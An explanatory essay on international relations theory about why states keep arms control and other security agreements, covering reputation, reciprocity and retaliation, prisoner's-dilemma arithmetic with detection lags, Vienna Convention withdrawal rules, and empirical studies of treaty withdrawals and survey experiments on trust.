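# Reputation and Reciprocity as Reasons for States to Keep Security Agreements

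## How reputation and reciprocity can make states keep agreements

A security agreement is a promise between governments about weapons or the use of force. It may cap missiles, ban poison gas or commit one country to defend another. Within a country, a court can order someone who breaks a contract to pay and have the money collected, but no court or police force can do that to a great power. Governments still sign security agreements and have kept some for decades, even at times when breaking them would have brought a clear gain.

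Scholars give two kinds of explanation for why states keep agreements, which Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls norm-based and instrumentalist. On the norm-based view, officials feel obliged to follow rules they accept as legitimate, so one should expect compliance by default. Instrumentalists assume that governments follow their own interests and have no particular commitment to law. They usually argue that a selfish government would keep an inconvenient promise because the later losses from a breach outweigh the immediate gains. The other side may stop complying too (reciprocity), and future partners may lose trust (reputation). The question became more pressing in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired. It also arises for any treaty on advanced artificial intelligence.

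### Keeping, breaking and leaving a treaty

A treaty might limit two countries, A and B, to 1,000 missiles each and require each to let the other's inspectors count them. A complies as long as its behaviour matches those terms, whatever its motive. It commits a breach if it builds a 1,001st missile while the treaty still binds it. It suspends the treaty if it stops performing some or all of its obligations, for example by turning inspectors away, while the treaty formally continues. Depending on A's grounds, a suspension may be lawful or may itself be a breach. A withdraws if it leaves by the procedure that the treaty provides, after which the treaty no longer limits its arsenal.

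Because the definition of compliance ignores motive, a high rate of compliance proves little about whether agreements restrain states. Keohane (2002), in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*, points out that governments might sign only what they meant to do anyway, or what a powerful state would force on them. We would then see many agreements, nearly all of them kept, even if legal norms had no influence. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, gives an example: if Iceland and Lesotho promised never to invade each other, we would learn nothing from the peace that followed. To see whether an agreement restrains a government, we have to look at cases where the government stood to gain by breaking it.

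### Three costs of a breach

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, set out the most developed instrumentalist theory in *How International Law Works* (2008). As Thompson summarises it, a government keeps agreements because of three fears. Reciprocity is the fear that if it breaks an agreement, others will stop complying with it too. For example, if country A builds more missiles than a treaty allows, country B does the same. Retaliation is the fear of a punishment that goes further and also hurts the state imposing it, such as B banning trade with A. Reputation is the fear of looking untrustworthy to those whose cooperation A will want later, including a country C that never signed the missile treaty.

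Reciprocity works for only a narrow range of agreements. When one state breaks an agreement, the other must be able to stop complying too, and this must hurt the violator. A missile cap meets both conditions, but a human rights treaty meets neither, since no government can credibly threaten to mistreat its own citizens in response to another government's abuses. Reciprocity also helps little when the violator keeps enjoying the benefits whatever the others do, as with clean air.

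Retaliation burdens the state that carries it out, so when a treaty has many parties, each would prefer that another retaliate. Guzman therefore relies mainly on reputation to explain why states comply. Rachel Brewster, a lawyer and political scientist, interprets him as saying that reputation is a major, and perhaps the primary, cause of compliance with international law.

Thompson thinks Guzman gives up on retaliation too early. In his model, a state deciding whether to punish a violation weighs the harm the violation does to it against the material cost of sanctions and the political harm if other countries object. To use invented numbers, suppose A's breach harms B by 10 and a trade ban would cost B 6. If its neighbours' resentment would harm B by another 3, B imposes the ban. If it would harm B by 5, B lets the breach pass, unless it can buy the neighbours' support. Even when B would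 impose the ban, the threat deters A only if the ban would hurt A more than compliance does. So a rich state with a large stake in a treaty may police it alone, and international institutions can help by persuading other countries that the punishment is law enforcement and not bullying.

The political scientist Robert Keohane had built an earlier version of the theory in *After Hegemony* (1984), which asked why governments set up international regimes, meaning shared rules and institutions on a subject such as trade. He argued that regimes make agreements easier to reach, supply information about what others are doing, and link issues together. Under the world trade rules of the time, for example, a discriminatory tariff was a violation with consequences for many later dealings. Looking back in 2002, Keohane named reciprocity and reputation as the theory's main guarantees of compliance. He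 counted threats of retaliation as reciprocity, whereas Guzman treats them separately. The distinction is useful for security agreements because once A has cheated, B may well want more missiles for its own protection, but would have to persuade itself to accept the losses from a trade ban.

### The arithmetic of reciprocity

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

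| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a missile treaty between countries A and B, if both comply, each gets 3, the value of a stable and cheap balance. If only one cheats, it gets 5 for its secret lead over its rival, and the country that complies gets 0. If both cheat, the result is an arms race, worth 1 to each. If A and B play once, A should cheat, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. The same reasoning applies to B, so both cheat and each gets 1.

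Treaties last for years, though, so the players meet again. Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a government puts on the next period relative to the present one. Suppose B complies until it sees A cheat and then cheats for ever, starting in the following period. A compares two streams of payoffs:

- Comply throughout: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)
- Cheat now: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

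Complying is at least as good for A as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or *d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator, 2, is what A gains in the period when it cheats unanswered. The denominator, 4, is the drop in A's payoff from that period to the arms race that follows. If a period is a year, A complies so long as it values a benefit next year at least half as much as the same benefit today. Most governments would easily meet this condition.

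Now suppose B needs four periods to respond. This detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and an effective response, includes the months B spends arguing over photographs and the years it spends building its own missiles. A collects 5 four times before its payoff falls to 1, so the condition becomes *d*⁴ ≥ 0.5, and *d* must be at least about 0.84.

For a government with a discount factor of 0.8, complying for ever is worth 15. Cheating is worth 9 if B responds after one period and about 16.8 if B responds after four. With everything else equal, the government therefore keeps the treaty if B responds after one period but breaks it if B takes four.

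A threshold of 0.84 means that next year's benefit must count for at least 84% of this year's. This is harder to meet than it may look, because the discount factor also includes the chance that the treaty will not survive until next year. A government that would otherwise weigh next year at 0.95, but sees a 10% chance each year of the treaty collapsing for some unrelated reason, has an effective factor of about 0.86. If that chance is 15%, the factor drops to 0.81 and the government cheats. Leaders who expect to lose office soon may discount even more steeply.

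Permanent cheating is the harshest response that reciprocity allows, but governments often prefer to rescue a treaty. In this game, if B responds promptly but forgives A after one period of mutual cheating, A gains 2 at once and loses 2 a period later, so A still gains overall from cheating at any discount factor below 1. If the mutual cheating lasts two periods, A does better by complying only when the discount factor is above about 0.62. Meeting the condition makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. If A and B each expect the other to cheat from the start, both will cheat, however patient they are.

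### What other governments learn from a breach

Reciprocity needs only two countries and one treaty, but reputation depends on what other governments believe about how reliably country A keeps its agreements. They base those beliefs on A's past conduct and revise them when A does something they did not expect. If they come to trust A less, A suffers in other agreements and with other partners. Country C, for example, may demand stricter inspections than it would of a state it trusted, want A to disarm first, or decline to sign.

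Guzman gives a simple account of how observers revise their view of a state's reputation. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it would lose no more than some amount X by doing so. They expect a state with a bad reputation to comply only if it would lose no more than a smaller amount, Y. Suppose that X is 10 and Y is 4. If a state would lose 7 by keeping a treaty, observers learn from its choice, because a reliable state would comply and an unreliable one would not. If it would lose 15, everyone expects a breach, so a breach changes nobody's mind. Guzman gives the example of a country in civil war that neglects an environmental treaty because its officials cannot safely reach parts of the territory.

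Hypothetical probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose C initially thinks there is a 50% chance that A is reliable. If reliable states would comply 95% of the time and unreliable ones 40%, a breach lowers C's estimate to about 8%. If the temptation is so strong that reliable states would comply only 10% of the time and unreliable ones 5%, the same breach lowers it only to 49%. This is a problem for security agreements, because observers will excuse more when the stakes are higher, so a government has less reason to fear for its reputation.

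A government also has more to lose by breaking an agreement if it hopes to make many others in the future. A pariah state that is unlikely to make any has little to lose. Some scholars think that a state has a separate reputation in each field, in which case breaking a missile treaty might not worry its trading partners.

Keohane came to doubt that reputation encourages compliance as much as he had first supposed. He studied the history of American foreign policy expecting to find that concern for reputation made the United States keep its commitments fairly regularly. He reports finding a great deal of concern, but also much ingenuity in escaping its consequences. In 1810 the United States seized West Florida from Spain and maintained that the territory had been part of the Louisiana Purchase. At the peace talks with Britain in 1814, American negotiators insisted that encroachment on Indian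 lands was no evidence of how the United States would treat boundaries with European nations. Keohane notes that he chose contested commitments, which are the most likely to fail, so his cases cannot show how often reputation works.

Reputation does not always make states keep agreements. Drawing on the legal scholar Philip Heymann, Keohane notes that for reputation to deter a breach, the breach must become known to somebody who has the means and motive to react, and whose reaction matters to the violator. Other countries may have to deal with a superpower even if they don't trust its promises. A government may also care more about its reputation for resolve (others' beliefs about how willing it is to fight or accept losses in a dispute), which can give it a reason to break an agreement.

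Guzman accepts most of this, but replies that reputation, like every other influence on a government, tips decisions that are otherwise close. His logic seems right to me, but the claim is smaller than the theory's prominence suggests, and Thompson is fair to say that it leaves a wide range of cases in which a rational government would cheat. The study that Keohane finds most telling, by the political scientist Beth Simmons, concerns money. After allowing for other influences, she found that governments that had legally committed to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were more likely to leave those payments free. She attributes this largely to reputation.

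### Why security is harder than trade

A result about foreign payments does not carry over easily to security agreements, because the gains from cheating on them can be much larger. If the 5 in the table is replaced with 9, the threshold for prompt detection rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With a lag of four periods, it rises to 0.93. Thompson reports that Guzman himself expects important security interests to outweigh reputation in many cases.

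States also tend to detect violations of security agreements more slowly than violations of trade agreements. Exporters notice a new tariff and complain to their government within weeks, but states keep weapons programmes secret and sometimes hide them in factories that also make harmless goods.

Some losses from cheating cannot be recovered. An exporter that loses two years of sales can win its customers back, and its government can raise tariffs in the meantime. But some military contests may allow one side to win outright, so a country that loses a war because its rival cheated may have no later period in which to respond. The threshold formula leaves out the payoff for complying while the partner cheats, because it covers only the temptation to cheat a trusted partner. That payoff matters once there is doubt about the partner. Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.8 and suspects that B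 may be a habitual cheat. If the payoff for complying alone is 0, A should start by complying unless it thinks the chance that B is a habitual cheat is above 86%. If the payoff is −50, A should comply only if it puts that chance below about 11%. A level of trust that is high enough for a trade deal may therefore be far too low for disarmament.

Security agreements can still work. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, and large warships are hard to hide. An arms race can also be so costly or dangerous that both sides dread it. If mutual cheating is worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold with prompt detection falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so even a very impatient government has reason to comply.

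### Lawful ways to stop complying

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets rules for how treaties begin, operate and end, gives reciprocity a legal form. Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. A breach is material if the violator repudiates the treaty without legal ground or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. If a treaty limited each side to 1,000 missiles, deploying one more would probably be a material breach, while submitting a data report a week late probably would not.

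The rules are tighter for treaties with more than two parties. The other parties can terminate the treaty, or suspend it together, only by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the obvious example, since a country can hardly rearm against one neighbour while staying disarmed towards the others. Under Article 60, one side's breach does not release the other from provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people.

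A government that invokes a breach must notify the other parties, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months for objections. If someone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. In the game, these steps lengthen the lag before B responds. Yet B cannot wait and see, because a party that knows of a breach and acquiesces in it loses the right to invoke it. Suspension is meant to be reversible, so while it lasts the parties must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation.

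A state can withdraw from a treaty even if no party has breached it. It may do so as the treaty provides, or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no provision on withdrawal, the Vienna Convention generally allows it only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In those cases, the state must give twelve months' notice.

Arms control treaties seldom rely on those default rules. Since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, many have included a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give notice, which is three months under both the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also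 requires the party to send the United Nations Security Council a statement of those events.

Requiring notice removes much of the reward for leaving. B can start building the day A announces its departure, so A's payoff falls from 3 towards 1 without several periods at 5 in between. This holds only if A keeps to the limits until the notice runs out. The effect on reputation is harder to predict. A lawful exit breaks no promise, and B knew about the clause when it signed. But B and C may still conclude that A leaves agreements once they become inconvenient, and ask for more in return the next time A wants an agreement.

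## Does breaking one agreement damage trust in others?

If country A breaks a missile treaty with country B, B will trust it less about missiles. That may do little to deter A, because B could stop complying in response anyway. Reputation adds to the deterrent only if the breach also makes A's other promises less believable, either to B on other subjects or to countries outside the treaty, and its effect depends largely on how far this distrust spreads.

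In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), the political scientist George Downs and the mathematician Michael Jones argue that breaking one agreement does not damage trust in all of a state's others. Many lawyers and political scientists have written as if it does, treating each state as having a single reputation that every breach puts at risk. Downs and Jones point out that states break agreements more often than one would expect if every breach endangered every other agreement. The same state is also often reliable under one agreement and unreliable under another. At the time, for example, the United States had paid its bills at NATO, the Western military alliance, but was behind on its United Nations dues. Officials at each organization knew about both records and planned around the one that affected them.

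A state may have separate reputations for different kinds of agreement, so breaking one agreement would not necessarily damage trust in the others. A government that builds its reputation deliberately might well choose to be reliable on trade and careless about pollution, and its partners would notice the difference. If reliability were instead part of a nation's character, the state would have a single reputation, but it should then be about equally reliable in all its agreements.

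### When a breach is informative

Downs and Jones note that treaties become harder or easier to keep after states sign them. A recession, for example, may make it hard for a government to repay foreign loans but have little effect on its pesticide rules. Governments rarely threaten to end a treaty permanently over a single breach. Downs and Jones think governments prefer some leniency because each expects to need it one day. Under the world trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), many members wanted weak enforcement because they knew that high unemployment might push them to raise tariffs temporarily. Some breaches are therefore normal, and partners learn roughly how many to expect under each treaty.

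A government can bear a heavier burden under a treaty as long as the treaty's benefits still outweigh that burden. Downs and Jones derive from this that when a state breaks one agreement, others should trust it less to keep a second only if similar pressures affect the burden of both and the state values the second no more than the one it broke.

Suppose state A has a fishing treaty with a small neighbour, worth 2 a year after the usual costs, and a military alliance worth 50. Budget trouble raises the yearly cost of keeping each agreement by the same amount. The probabilities below are invented.

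| Rise in A's costs | Chance in a given year | Fishing treaty | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 70% | A complies | A complies |
| More than 2, up to 50 | 29% | A breaks it | A complies |
| More than 50 | 1% | A breaks it | A breaks it |

At the start of the year, A's allies put the chance that it will desert them at 1%. If A then breaks the fishing treaty, they learn that A's costs have risen by more than 2. That happens in 30 years out of 100, and costs rise enough to end the alliance in only one of those 30, so the allies' estimate rises to about 3%. If A deserts the alliance instead, the neighbour's estimate of the chance that A will break the fishing treaty rises from 30% to 100%. But if A breaks the fishing treaty because fish stocks collapsed, which does not make the alliance more expensive, the allies' estimate stays at 1%.

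When the same pressure affects both agreements, the allies learn a little from seeing the minor one broken, slightly more than Downs and Jones allow. Their example from Haiti shows how small the effect is. When a few Haitian security men turned away American troops who were trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a United Nations mission, an American policymaker reportedly called it a blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that he then advised anyone to call Germany and confirm that the United States would still defend it. German officials would never have supposed that Washington valued the two commitments equally.

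Reputation therefore protects strong states better than weak ones. If state A breaks a promise to a small country, its large partners can assume that they matter more to A, and only other small countries need to worry. This does not apply to treaties that a state cannot break towards one partner alone, such as a limit on pollution. When A breaks a treaty of this kind, the damage to trust depends on how much A values the treaty as a whole.

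Downs and Jones expect the breach of a security agreement to reduce trust widely, because a shock big enough to upset such an agreement will probably disturb trade and human rights commitments too. They conclude that reputation encourages compliance most in trade and security, and least in environmental protection and human rights. Guzman, however, expects observers to excuse a breach when the temptation was overwhelming. The two views are compatible if we distinguish a state's circumstances from its character. If a state abandons a missile limit because a neighbour has invaded it, other governments may expect it to neglect its trade agreements while the war lasts, without concluding that it is a less honest partner.

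Governments also have few chances to show how reliable they are on security. A trade agreement tests its members all the time, but years may pass before anyone calls on a defensive alliance. Downs and Jones therefore expect separate reputations to form more slowly in security, especially for new states and new regimes. With so little evidence, observers may have to judge a government by its conduct in other areas.

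The theory also requires observers to know how much A values each agreement and what drives its costs, and A has good reason to exaggerate how much it values them. Downs and Jones concede that governments may not make distinctions this fine. They report finding hardly any examples in the literature of a breach in one field ruining a state's reputation in all the others, but they did not test the theory on data.

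### Lost trust and linkage penalties

States sometimes respond to a breach on one subject with punishment on another. Downs and Jones think that most such cases are linkage penalties, in which one state punishes another in one issue area to change its conduct in a different one, without having lost trust in the area where it imposes the punishment. Governments imposed sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement on weapons inspections because they wanted it to accept the inspections, not because they worried that it would also default on its loans. Other countries imposed sanctions on South Africa in the last years of apartheid for much the same reason, though no treaty was at issue.

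A government that has lost trust in a state that broke an agreement will cooperate less where another breach would hurt it most, while a government imposing a linkage penalty will cooperate less where this hurts the other state most. We can therefore often tell the two motives apart by seeing which kinds of cooperation a government cuts. The United States threatened from time to time to oppose China's entry into the WTO because of its human rights record. It did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, as it might have if it had come to doubt China's word in general.

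Distrust and linkage penalties differ as deterrents because a state can distrust another without burdening itself, while a linkage penalty, like any retaliation, burdens whoever imposes it. Downs and Jones note that linkage penalties are also less effective against larger and more powerful states. If a nuclear power breaks an arms control treaty, all other states can lower their opinion of it, but few can punish it through trade.

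### Ripples on a lake

Guzman thinks separate reputations would weaken his theory only slightly. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, he argues, each trade decision affects that reputation more. A government that hopes for many more trade agreements then has a stronger reason to keep the ones it has, though it has a weaker reason in fields where it wants few agreements. By the same logic, a government that expects a missile treaty to be its last arms control agreement has almost no reason to protect its reputation in arms control.

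He also doubts that reputations are completely separate. His 2008 book compares the damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, which are greatest at the point of impact and weaker further away. He reasons that a government that breaks one promise probably cares less about the future than others had believed, which makes it a slightly worse partner on any subject.

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, replies that a breach may instead show observers that a government disagrees with the treaty's purpose. Governments keep treaties partly because they respect the law and partly because they, or their voters, agree with what the treaty is for. If a Green party wins an election, other countries may expect it to break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, but also to keep environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did. A breach of the trade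 agreement would then raise their trust in its environmental promises. Something similar could happen in security. If a state sends weapons to an ally under attack, in breach of a treaty on arms exports, its other allies may well feel safer.

Brewster also complains that Guzman's account fits almost any outcome. In 2002 the United States raised tariffs on steel in violation of WTO rules. One could use his theory to argue that the breach would damage trust in American promises of every kind for years, or that it would matter only for trade in politically sensitive goods. The complaint seems fair about the size of the effect, which the theory leaves open. But one can test the ripple image's prediction that trust falls most on the subject of the breach and less on more distant subjects.

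The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty want as many countries as possible to be bound by it, so, as Brewster points out, shutting out a violator would defeat their purpose. If breaking the treaty hurt a state's reputation only on non-proliferation, the state would have little to fear from that loss. For reputation to deter violations of a treaty like this, a violator has to stand to lose something on another subject.

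### What happens to states that leave treaties

The largest body of evidence concerns withdrawals, which are easier to study than breaches because governments announce them. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt used the United Nations' treaty register to examine 2,579 treaties with three or more parties over the years 1945 to 2010. He found 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that others stayed in.

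For each withdrawal, he counted how many of the departing state's treaties other states joined each year, separately for members and non-members of the abandoned treaty. To make the comparison fair, he matched each member with non-members that had similar power, a similar level of democracy, and a similar record of cooperation and trade with the departing state. Then he checked whether the two groups' rates of joining diverged after the withdrawal.

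Over the seven years beginning with a state's withdrawal from a treaty, its fellow members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with it, relative to non-members. The average treaty has about 25 members. Schmidt calculates that together they would have ratified 368 treaties to which the departing state belonged if it had not withdrawn, but ratify about 339 when it does. The members' behaviour did not change before the announcement, so relations had probably not already soured for some other reason. Non-members went on joining treaties with the departing state as often as before.

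This result is hard to explain with reputation theory. Everybody can see a withdrawal, so if it showed that a state was unreliable, non-members should have become warier too. Schmidt concludes that governments react mainly to their own experience. Fellow members bear the losses and feel let down, while non-members have no particular grievance. Downs, Jones and Guzman disagreed about how far distrust spreads from one subject to another, but in Schmidt's data the subject matters less than whether a government was a member of the agreement the state left.

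The treaty's subject does matter among fellow members. When a state left an economic or security treaty, fellow members also joined fewer environmental and human rights treaties with it, but when it left an environmental or human rights treaty, their economic and security cooperation with it declined much less. This roughly matches Downs and Jones's expectation that trade and security breaches have wider effects. However, the spillover shrinks when Schmidt removes treaties that the United Nations files under both headings. He also finds larger effects when a major power leaves, so strength does not seem to protect a state from the reaction.

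Schmidt's finding about "economic or security" treaties rests almost entirely on economic ones, since 121 of the 222 withdrawals were from economic treaties and only 9 were from security treaties. Schmidt leaves out two-party treaties because the register seldom shows which side ended them, and this excludes all the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. The data also don't cover states that stay in a treaty and secretly violate it. In all but two of the 222 cases, the departing state gave any notice the treaty required. Non-members may have seen no reason to distrust a government that followed the rules, and might react differently to one caught hiding missiles. A wary government may also still join a treaty but insist on stricter inspections, which a count of ratifications would miss.

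Because he has so few security cases, Schmidt looks closely at one. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces and told American troops to leave. President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials not to take reprisals, but senior Americans and West Germans still pressed for extra concessions to punish France. Relative to non-members, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until de Gaulle died in 1970, and were back to the earlier level by 1972. The Soviet ambassador in Paris, by contrast, said his government would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France.

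Not much of this looks like lost trust in the strict sense. The officials who wanted to punish France were retaliating. Britain saw a chance to revive its bid to join the European Economic Community, because France was now estranged from the other members. The Soviet Union had good reason to welcome a split in NATO, so its friendliness is weak evidence of how reliable it thought France was. When two states sign fewer treaties together, the cause may be distrust, anger or opportunism. Schmidt's figures cannot separate these causes, so the 7.9% is not a measure of reputation alone. A government that is thinking of leaving a treaty may not care about the cause, since it loses the cooperation in any case.

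Some of the damage falls on states that did nothing wrong. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, finds that when a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members reform that treaty more often, but reforms of similar treaties with comparable memberships become rarer. The decrease is larger than the increase.

### Leaving international organizations

Two other political scientists, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, find signs that outsiders do react when states leave international organizations. They searched news reports and archives and counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 (*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, 2026). According to their *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), countries that withdraw tend to get worse ratings for political risk and to lose investors' confidence. They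 are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with them.

Investors and risk analysts are not members of any of these organizations, and the whole United Nations General Assembly votes on the temporary seats. So part of the reaction seems to come from outsiders to whom the departing state had promised nothing. A reputational theory predicts such a reaction, but Schmidt did not find one.

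Another possible explanation is that countries often leave organizations when they are in trouble for other reasons. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States after coups had led to their suspension from regional bodies, and an analyst would surely have rated them lower for the coups alone. More generally, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries are more likely to withdraw when their policies have drifted from other members' and when their power is declining. Either could lose a country votes in the General Assembly even if everyone still trusted its word.

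In tests on economic organizations, states that withdrew suffered little material harm on average. The two scholars had expected this, partly because states that would lose a lot by leaving tend to stay. About half of the states that leave an organization later rejoin it. Many had left as a bargaining tactic, to force changes they could not get from inside. Other members may therefore see them as hard bargainers, and not as the unreliable partners that reputation theory predicts.

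The evidence on security agreements is indirect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, a definition that covers NATO but not two-party treaties such as New START. One of the penalties they found, in elections to the UN Security Council, also cannot affect the states that matter most in nuclear arms control, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have permanent seats.

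### What citizens fear and what foreigners think

Neither set of data measures beliefs directly, and both cover withdrawals rather than breaches. Paired surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in late 2016 asked about beliefs after a breach, though only in an imaginary case. All participants read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States promising not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that independent monitors had found South Korea keeping this promise with captured North Korean special forces, while others read that the monitors had found South Korea breaking it. In the scenario, the two countries were now considering a new treaty to protect historical monuments and artefacts in wartime. The Americans said how likely they thought South Korea was to keep the new treaty. The South Koreans said how likely they thought Americans would be to expect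 South Korea to keep it.

News of the breach lowered the Americans' estimate by 23.3 percentage points. It lowered the South Koreans' estimate of American trust by 12.6 points, but the two figures are not comparable because the questions and languages differed. In both countries, people thought that mistreating prisoners was somewhat relevant to a promise about monuments.

Another part of the experiment tested whether a broken treaty does less damage to trust when the new treaty covers a less similar subject. Everyone read that South Korea had broken its promise, and only the subject of the new treaty varied. The Americans trusted South Korea least to keep another treaty on prisoners. They trusted it 4.7 points more on artefacts, and a further 10 points more on trade tariffs, which is the pattern that Guzman's ripples would produce. The South Koreans expected Americans to be 5.9 points more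 trusting about artefacts than about prisoners, but only a further 1.7 points more trusting about tariffs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They underestimated how readily Americans would treat trade as a separate matter.

Americans may simply find promises about tariffs easier to believe, which could also explain their result. The study can't rule this out because no participants judged a tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had kept its word. In explaining their answers in their own words, Americans tended to say that the topics were unrelated, which supports the ripple reading but doesn't prove it.

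If governments make the same mistake as the South Korean public, they may keep agreements because they fear a wider loss of trust than they would really suffer. That fear would be enough to deter a breach, since governments decide whether to comply based on what they expect to happen. But the survey respondents were ordinary citizens of two allied countries, and South Korea depends on the United States for its defence. Americans may have been inclined to excuse an ally, and South Koreans may have been unusually anxious about losing their protector. Rivals that limit each other's missiles have no such friendship, and the officials who judge a breach will know far more about it than someone who has read a paragraph in a survey.

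## Whose reputation is it: the state, the regime or the leader?

Suppose country A's government breaks a missile treaty and loses an election a year later. Country B must decide whether to trust the new government, which may have opposed the breach. If B blames only the ministers who broke the treaty, the election has already repaired most of the damage to A's reputation, but if B blames A as a country, the new government inherits the distrust.

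Guzman's theory avoids this problem by treating the state as if it were one long-lived person who makes the decisions and later bears the consequences. Brewster objects that governments make the decisions and are replaced over time.

### Losses that fall on the next government

A state may last for centuries, but a government that expects to leave office in two years has little selfish reason to care what happens to the state's reputation in ten. In the missile game, even permanent cheating by B is a short punishment for ministers in A who count only the years they expect to be in office. If B responds after one year, ministers with two years left gain by cheating, just as they would if B forgave A after a year. If B needs four years to respond, a government at the start of a four-year term loses nothing by cheating.

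Losses of reputation may take even longer to arrive than these losses from reciprocity, because a country C that distrusts A can penalize it for its record only when the two next negotiate.

Brewster adds that the same government may care more about reputation at some times than at others. An American president may value it more in the first year of a term than in a re-election year. A dictator with firm support at home may plan for decades, while one who faces an uprising may think only about next month. We also can't infer how far ahead a leader was looking from how long he stayed in office. Gerhard Schröder governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose the 2002 election, and he may have expected to lose it too. Loyalty to a party can make a departing leader look further ahead, though elections can shorten a party's outlook as well.

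Few leaders are as indifferent to the future as the ministers in the example. Many care about their place in history, and the diplomats who advise them may still be in office when the next negotiation begins. But Brewster's argument requires only that governments give less than full weight to the state's later losses, which seems hard to deny.

### Where observers put the blame

Her second argument is that observers see elections as well as breaches. If they expect the new government to behave differently, they can infer less about the future from the old one's conduct, so the breach does less reputational damage and the damage is easier to repair.

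Brewster illustrates this with the American prison at Guantanamo Bay. Many commentators said that President George W. Bush's administration had harmed the country's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners and others in war. Brewster argued in 2009 that how easily the next administration could repair the harm depended on what foreigners thought had caused the violations.

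Other states that lost trust in the United States under Bush might blame the views of Bush and his officials, in which case a president with different views could restore trust fairly quickly. They might instead conclude that American voters would support policies like his, and then trust would return only if voters chose more moderate leaders several times in a row. Or they might blame a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in foreign affairs, especially in wartime. Restoring trust could then take a constitutional change or a long history of consistent conduct by presidents.

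A reputation that belongs to the state survives changes of government, as Guzman's theory requires. But if it is so durable that no single government can do much to improve or damage it, no government has much reason to protect it. Brewster argues that such a reputation may help others predict the state's compliance without causing it.

Reputation should restrain a government most when observers' blame for a breach will carry over enough to have later consequences, and the people deciding whether to breach expect to face those consequences. Both conditions may hold for a leader who hopes to govern for another ten years, but probably not for a president in the final year of a last term, whether observers blame the state, the regime or the leader.

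### Experiments on leaders and countries

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, expected observers to attach a reputation mainly to whoever has most influence over the decision. If one person controls foreign policy, that person's record is the best guide to what the country will do next, but the country's record is more useful if parliament, a party or a powerful bureaucracy constrains the leader.

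In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Everyone read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B, but the details varied at random. Country A had either stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, under either its present leader or the previous one. The leader had either "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

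Their average estimate of the chance that A would stand firm was 35% if it had backed down before and 80% if it had stood firm, a difference of 45 percentage points. When A had since changed leaders, its past conduct still made a difference of 35 points, so most of the reputation stayed with the country. Past conduct made a larger difference when the same leader was still in power, by 16 points for leaders with very little control and 24 for leaders with complete control.

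The team repeated the experiment in February 2015 with a detailed imaginary crisis between the United States and Iran. Iran's past conduct now moved estimates by 34 points. Having the same leader added 5 points if he had little influence and 11 if he had a lot. The pattern was the same as in the first experiment, but the leader mattered less once participants had a real country to think about.

In *Reputation for Resolve*, Lupton (2021) puts more weight on individual leaders and argues that new leaders quickly acquire their own reputations through what they say and do. In one of her experiments, participants followed a dispute through several stages and chose which information to look at, such as a foreign leader's statements, the leader's conduct or the state's past behaviour. Leaders who stood firm in a crisis seemed tougher afterwards, and early impressions influenced later ones.

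In a second experiment, reported in her chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a new leader replaced a predecessor with a known record. Participants judged the new leader's resolve independently of what the predecessor had done, although the state's general reputation and its interest in the dispute still influenced their judgments.

This seems to conflict with the large country effect that Renshon and colleagues found, but their participants knew nothing about what the new leader had done and could judge only by the country's record. Observers may rely on that record at first, then switch to the leader's own as evidence arrives.

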